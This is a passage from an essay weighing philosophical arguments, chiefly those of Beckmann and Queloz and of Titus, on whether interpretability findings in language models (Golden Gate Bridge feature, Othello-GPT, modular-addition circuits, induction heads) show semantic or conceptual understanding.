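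Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active when text in many languages named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received a picture of the bridge. It activated most strongly only for that bridge, so it wasn't simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought every conversation back to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge.

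The range of inputs is impressive, because very different words and pixels led to the same direction in the model's activation space. The intervention shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge. But at ten times the feature's usual maximum, the model is far from normal operation, so this is limited evidence that it ordinarily relies on the feature. A better test would suppress the feature during ordinary questions about the bridge and check whether those answers get worse while answers about other bridges do not.

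### A board reconstructed from moves

Othello-GPT provides the evidence for state-of-the-world understanding. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of a square. Li and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style model, on such lists without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to produce legal moves. It also did so when tested on games that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, after they had withheld all such games from training.

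To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict some property from a model's activations. Linear probes were poor at identifying the state of each square, but non-linear ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. However, a powerful probe might compute the board state itself from information about the moves. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes succeed almost perfectly when they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model had encoded the board relative to the player about to move.

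Both teams also changed the board encoded in the model. Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc, and Nanda and colleagues erased a disc that a player had placed. In each case, the model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is the most important part of the evidence because it shows that the predictions depend on the encoded board. Attention must be involved, since only heads can bring earlier moves to the current position, but probing the residual stream doesn't show which heads do this or how.

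Beckmann and Queloz are careful not to overextend the result. Othello has 64 squares, each with three possible states, and no hidden information. It also differs from ordinary language because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas no amount of text fully determines where a lost cat is. A model that works out everything the list implies has therefore worked out the board. Othello-GPT shows that predicting sequences can lead a network to track a state of affairs that is never stated in the sequence, but it does not face the difficulty that makes grounding a problem for models of the real world.

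### Rules and shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz base their case for principled understanding on the clock algorithm for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on its training examples but did badly on new ones, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly 100% on those too. In that time, it had replaced a memorised table with a procedure that works for every pair of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because the procedure relies on a mathematical truth, unifies many separate facts and extends to new cases.

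The pizza networks also add correctly, although their attention only averages the two numbers, which makes attention's role in understanding less clear. If compressing many sums into one procedure is enough for understanding, then both kinds of network understand modular addition, and how much attention contributes is an implementation detail.

Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding crystallised, because training fixed the procedure in the parameters. Fluid understanding would involve finding a new rule while solving a problem. They say language models usually struggle with the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Later models have scored much higher on the first version of the test, but we can't tell from a score alone whether a model found new rules while solving the puzzles.

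They also stress that better mechanisms do not always replace worse ones. Othello-GPT relies partly on narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common near the end. Late in the game, the model seems to depend less on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules suffice once few squares are empty.

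In larger models, other mechanisms can outweigh a sound one. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms that found a circuit sensitive to logical form alongside others sensitive to content. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples, vegetations and institutions than an equally valid one about apples, edible fruits and fruits. If the formal circuit amounts to some understanding of logic, the model had that understanding but gave it too little weight. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary in expertise and mostly work alone. They conclude that one can't tell, even from a long record of correct answers, whether a unifying principle or many shortcuts produced them.

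### Why correct answers are not enough

Grzankowski argued in 2024 that how a system carries out a process matters to whether it understands, so we need evidence from inside it. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with an imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its replies could be as good as a person's, but few people would say that it understood them.

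Modular addition is a small, real example of this. A network that has memorised the addition table and one that has learned the clock algorithm give the same answers on the training examples but different answers on new ones. Behavioural tests can therefore do much to distinguish memorisation from a learned algorithm if they include cases that the system could not have stored. With a model trained on much of the internet, it is often hard to be sure which cases those are.

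Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, considers why we don't usually demand such evidence about one another. We see a wide range of other people's behaviour, know something of the inner workings behind it from our own case, and have similar brains. Animals share some of our biology and evolutionary history. None of this supports a similar inference from a chatbot's fluent replies, and people tend to attribute minds to machines too readily. Even Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, gave its users a strong impression that it understood them.

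Her argument that language models do not understand rests on what she calls the Functioning Criterion. Under this criterion, a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its states help to causally explain its behaviour. Meanings meet this condition if the best explanation of the behaviour refers to them, and they need not be a force over and above the arithmetic. She leaves open whether understanding also requires something else, such as consciousness.

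Titus thinks there is a simpler explanation for language models. People use words in an orderly way, so where a word tends to occur correlates closely with what it means. A system sensitive only to patterns of occurrence will therefore produce text that looks meaningful. She calls this the Statistical Hypothesis.

Titus's most detailed example concerns a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Their subjects read about Linda, a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and tended to judge it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia (2017) found the same pattern in word vectors from models trained to predict nearby words. The average of the vectors for "feminist bank teller" was closer to the description of Linda than the average for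 "bank teller" was. He suggested that similar representations might underlie the human judgement. Titus replies that the words in the description often occur near the word "feminist", which is enough to produce the result even if nothing in the system is sensitive to what a feminist is.

She extends the argument to transformers. A model can summarise an article, for example, by using repeated terms, the first sentences of paragraphs and phrases such as "I will argue that". Since developers train these models to predict text, she thinks their more complicated architecture most plausibly encodes the same kind of statistical information in finer detail.

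### Whether circuits answer the Statistical Hypothesis

Titus takes seriously the reply that a model might predict text so well because it has become sensitive to meaning. She agrees that causal abstraction is a promising way to test this, but she does not accept the best case then available, an analysis of BERT by Geiger and colleagues. They had fine-tuned BERT on labelled sentences designed to teach it the structure they then found. They had also not ruled out a rival causal model whose variables tracked word statistics. She argues that the semantic model supports the claim of understanding only if it explains the system better than this rival does.

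When she wrote, she knew of no such analysis for GPT-3 or its successors. Researchers have since traced many circuits in models trained only to predict text, and some of their findings support her side. For example, GPT-2 small correctly predicts that Mary receives the drink from John, and Wang and colleagues found that the circuit behind this prediction works mainly by avoiding the repeated name. In this case, behaviour that looks like a grasp of who gave what to whom comes largely from the pattern of words.

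Wang and colleagues' baseline sentences also described someone giving something, so their method could not have identified a head that contributed by representing giving. Their results show that the model does not need such a representation to choose between the two names, but it might still use one to predict that a name comes next.

Othello-GPT is evidence against Titus's more general expectation that training for prediction is unlikely to make a model sensitive to anything beyond statistics. Nobody labelled the squares for it. When researchers alter a single disc in the model's representation of the board and leave the list of moves unchanged, an explanation that refers to the board readily predicts the result. An explanation based on how often moves follow one another would have to account for that result too. Titus asked for this comparison, and it favours the explanation that refers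 to the board. But her claim is about the meanings of words, and success in a game whose state follows from the text doesn't show that models of ordinary language work in the same way.

The heads that compare a colour with a banana are closer to the evidence she needs, but both hypotheses can explain them, because "yellow" fits bananas and the two words presumably often appear together. A better test would use cases where common phrases and common facts differ, such as "black sheep", a familiar idiom even though most sheep are white. If the heads treated "white" as the colour that fits, the frequency of neighbouring words would not explain it. The same heads also separate correct from incorrect sums, which is some evidence that they make a more general comparison, since fruit colours and additions have few words in common.

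A defender of the Statistical Hypothesis could always appeal to subtler statistics, such as how writers describe flocks on a hillside. This flexibility is a weakness, because any regularity that a model learns from text is in some sense a statistic of text, and the hypothesis can therefore accommodate nearly any finding after the fact. It becomes a testable alternative only when someone specifies which statistics the model tracks and what should happen under intervention. If those statistics had to include a variable that behaves in every test as if it represented the usual colour of sheep, the two sides would agree about the model's internals and disagree only about whether to call the variable semantic.

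Titus has reason to resist at that point, because she also thinks meaning reaches beyond text. She argues that to be sensitive to how often tables and chairs occur together, a system must be sensitive to tables and chairs, not just to the words. If semantic understanding requires this, finding a circuit can't establish it, because a circuit describes only what happens between the model's input and its output. The evidence would have to come from how the model's states came to be connected with furniture. Circuit research can therefore answer one part of her challenge, which variables explain the model's behaviour, and in some cases it already has. The other part, whether those variables are about the world, is the vector grounding problem again.

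Her argument from training is weaker than either. She infers what a model tracks largely from what its developers optimised it to do, but a system can meet an optimisation target by tracking other things. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and it has produced animals that track predators, food and each other's moods.

### What matching and copying is evidence for

The induction head is a good test of these arguments because researchers understand its mechanism well. Beckmann and Queloz say that its match-and-copy procedure does not embody a principle that connects facts. They still count it as a step toward doing so, because it works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that were absent from the model's training data.

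That generality counts against the claim that language models only store how often particular words follow one another, because such a model could not continue a sequence of random tokens. But it is not evidence of semantic understanding, since a rule that works on random tokens does not depend on their meaning. The head would copy a patient's old dose after the second "take" as readily as it copies a surname.

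The head is not evidence that the model lacks understanding either. People often use procedures that do not depend on meaning. A clerk can copy an unfamiliar surname letter by letter without knowing whose it is, and still understand the rest of the document.

The head does change how much we can learn from the model's successes. Suppose it makes the model complete "Dr." with "Hilty" 95% of the time, whether or not anything in the model represents Hilty as a person. By Bayes' rule, a correct completion then multiplies the odds that the model represents her by 0.95/0.95, which leaves them unchanged. Before anyone knew about induction heads, the same success might reasonably have seemed like evidence that the model was following the story. If the model instead says, correctly, that Dr. Hilty can probably read an X-ray, literal copying can't explain it unless the text says so, although Titus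 could still explain it by the words that tend to occur near "Dr.".

Other heads of the same general type may be more informative. Beckmann and Queloz mention Feucht and colleagues' distinction between token induction heads and concept induction heads. Related research describes heads that continue a pattern when the earlier text contains a translation of the current word instead of the word itself. Because this match depends on something the two words share besides their spelling, it is better evidence of conceptual understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, though the head may move information in much the same way.

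### Parts and wholes

A model might understand something even if none of its heads does, just as a person can understand English although none of their neurons does. In John Searle's thought experiment from 1980, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies convince people outside that he speaks the language. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system might understand Chinese although he does not. Whether or not that reply is right, showing that one component merely follows rules doesn't settle whether the whole system understands.

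Parts of a model can do together what none of them can do alone. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, while others compute its last digit. The estimate can't distinguish 95 from 92, and the last digit can't distinguish 95 from 25, but combining them gives the right answer. A researcher who examined only one of these mechanisms could wrongly conclude that the model can't add.

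But the fact that the parts could compose is not evidence that they have. A warehouse full of dictionaries contains a lot of information about Chinese without understanding any of it. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, understanding requires that the parts connect in ways that unify many cases, and that these connections guide what the model does. Researchers can test for this by replacing the activations of the supposed unifying mechanism across a wide range of examples and seeing whether the answers change as predicted. They could then check how often a shortcut overrides the mechanism, a test on which the syllogism circuit would do poorly.

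The inference also fails when it starts from a part that seems to grasp something. The Golden Gate Bridge feature may well represent the bridge, but whether the model understands the bridge depends on what the rest of the model does with the feature. The feature would support very little understanding if it only made the words "San Francisco" more likely, and much more if it also helped the model work out that closing the bridge would lengthen someone's drive north.

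Different mechanisms produce different answers, so the question of whether "the model" understands may have no single reply. A more precise question is whether the mechanism that controls a certain kind of answer, on a certain range of inputs, unifies those cases in the way that understanding them requires. Beckmann and Queloz similarly recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task, instead of placing all language models at one level of understanding. People are also inconsistent and rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a more general principle. They see only scattered early signs of this ability in language models.

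### Words that assume the answer

Titus puts an asterisk after "attention", "knowledge" and "learning" when she uses them in their technical senses, because the connection between attention* and attention, for example, is part of the debate. This is a sensible precaution. Someone attending to a speaker usually has a reason to, and has less attention left for other things. A head gives some weight to every position it can use, many other heads do the same in parallel, and much of the weight may go to the first token when the head has no useful information to add. It would be a mistake to say that the model was then attending to the first word in the everyday sense.

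"Retrieval" is at least as suggestive, because a person who retrieves something generally wants it and recognises it when they find it. Wu and colleagues call a head a "retrieval head" if its largest weight often falls on a token that the model is copying, a criterion that does not test for recognition.

Beckmann and Queloz sometimes mix the two vocabularies. They describe the residual stream as the model's evolving understanding of a token, and a head's query as a question about which properties a text ascribes to a creature. These descriptions make the mechanism easier to follow, but they come before the argument that the model has conceptual understanding, and a reader could easily take them as part of the evidence for that understanding.

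Deflationary vocabulary has the same effect in the other direction. Titus classifies language models as "Statistics-of-Occurrence Models" because their developers either designed them to represent statistics of occurrence or trained them to predict text from those statistics. The name makes it sound as if we already know what a model trained to predict text comes to track, but that is the question at issue. The word "mere" in "mere pattern matching" has a similar effect, since understanding might turn out to consist of sufficiently elaborate pattern matching.

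One safeguard is to restate the evidence without the disputed words. The Othello results can be fully restated this way. Researchers changed the activations that encoded one disc, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. But restating the claim that a head "asks" what properties a creature has leaves only a vector, a set of dot products and a weighted sum.
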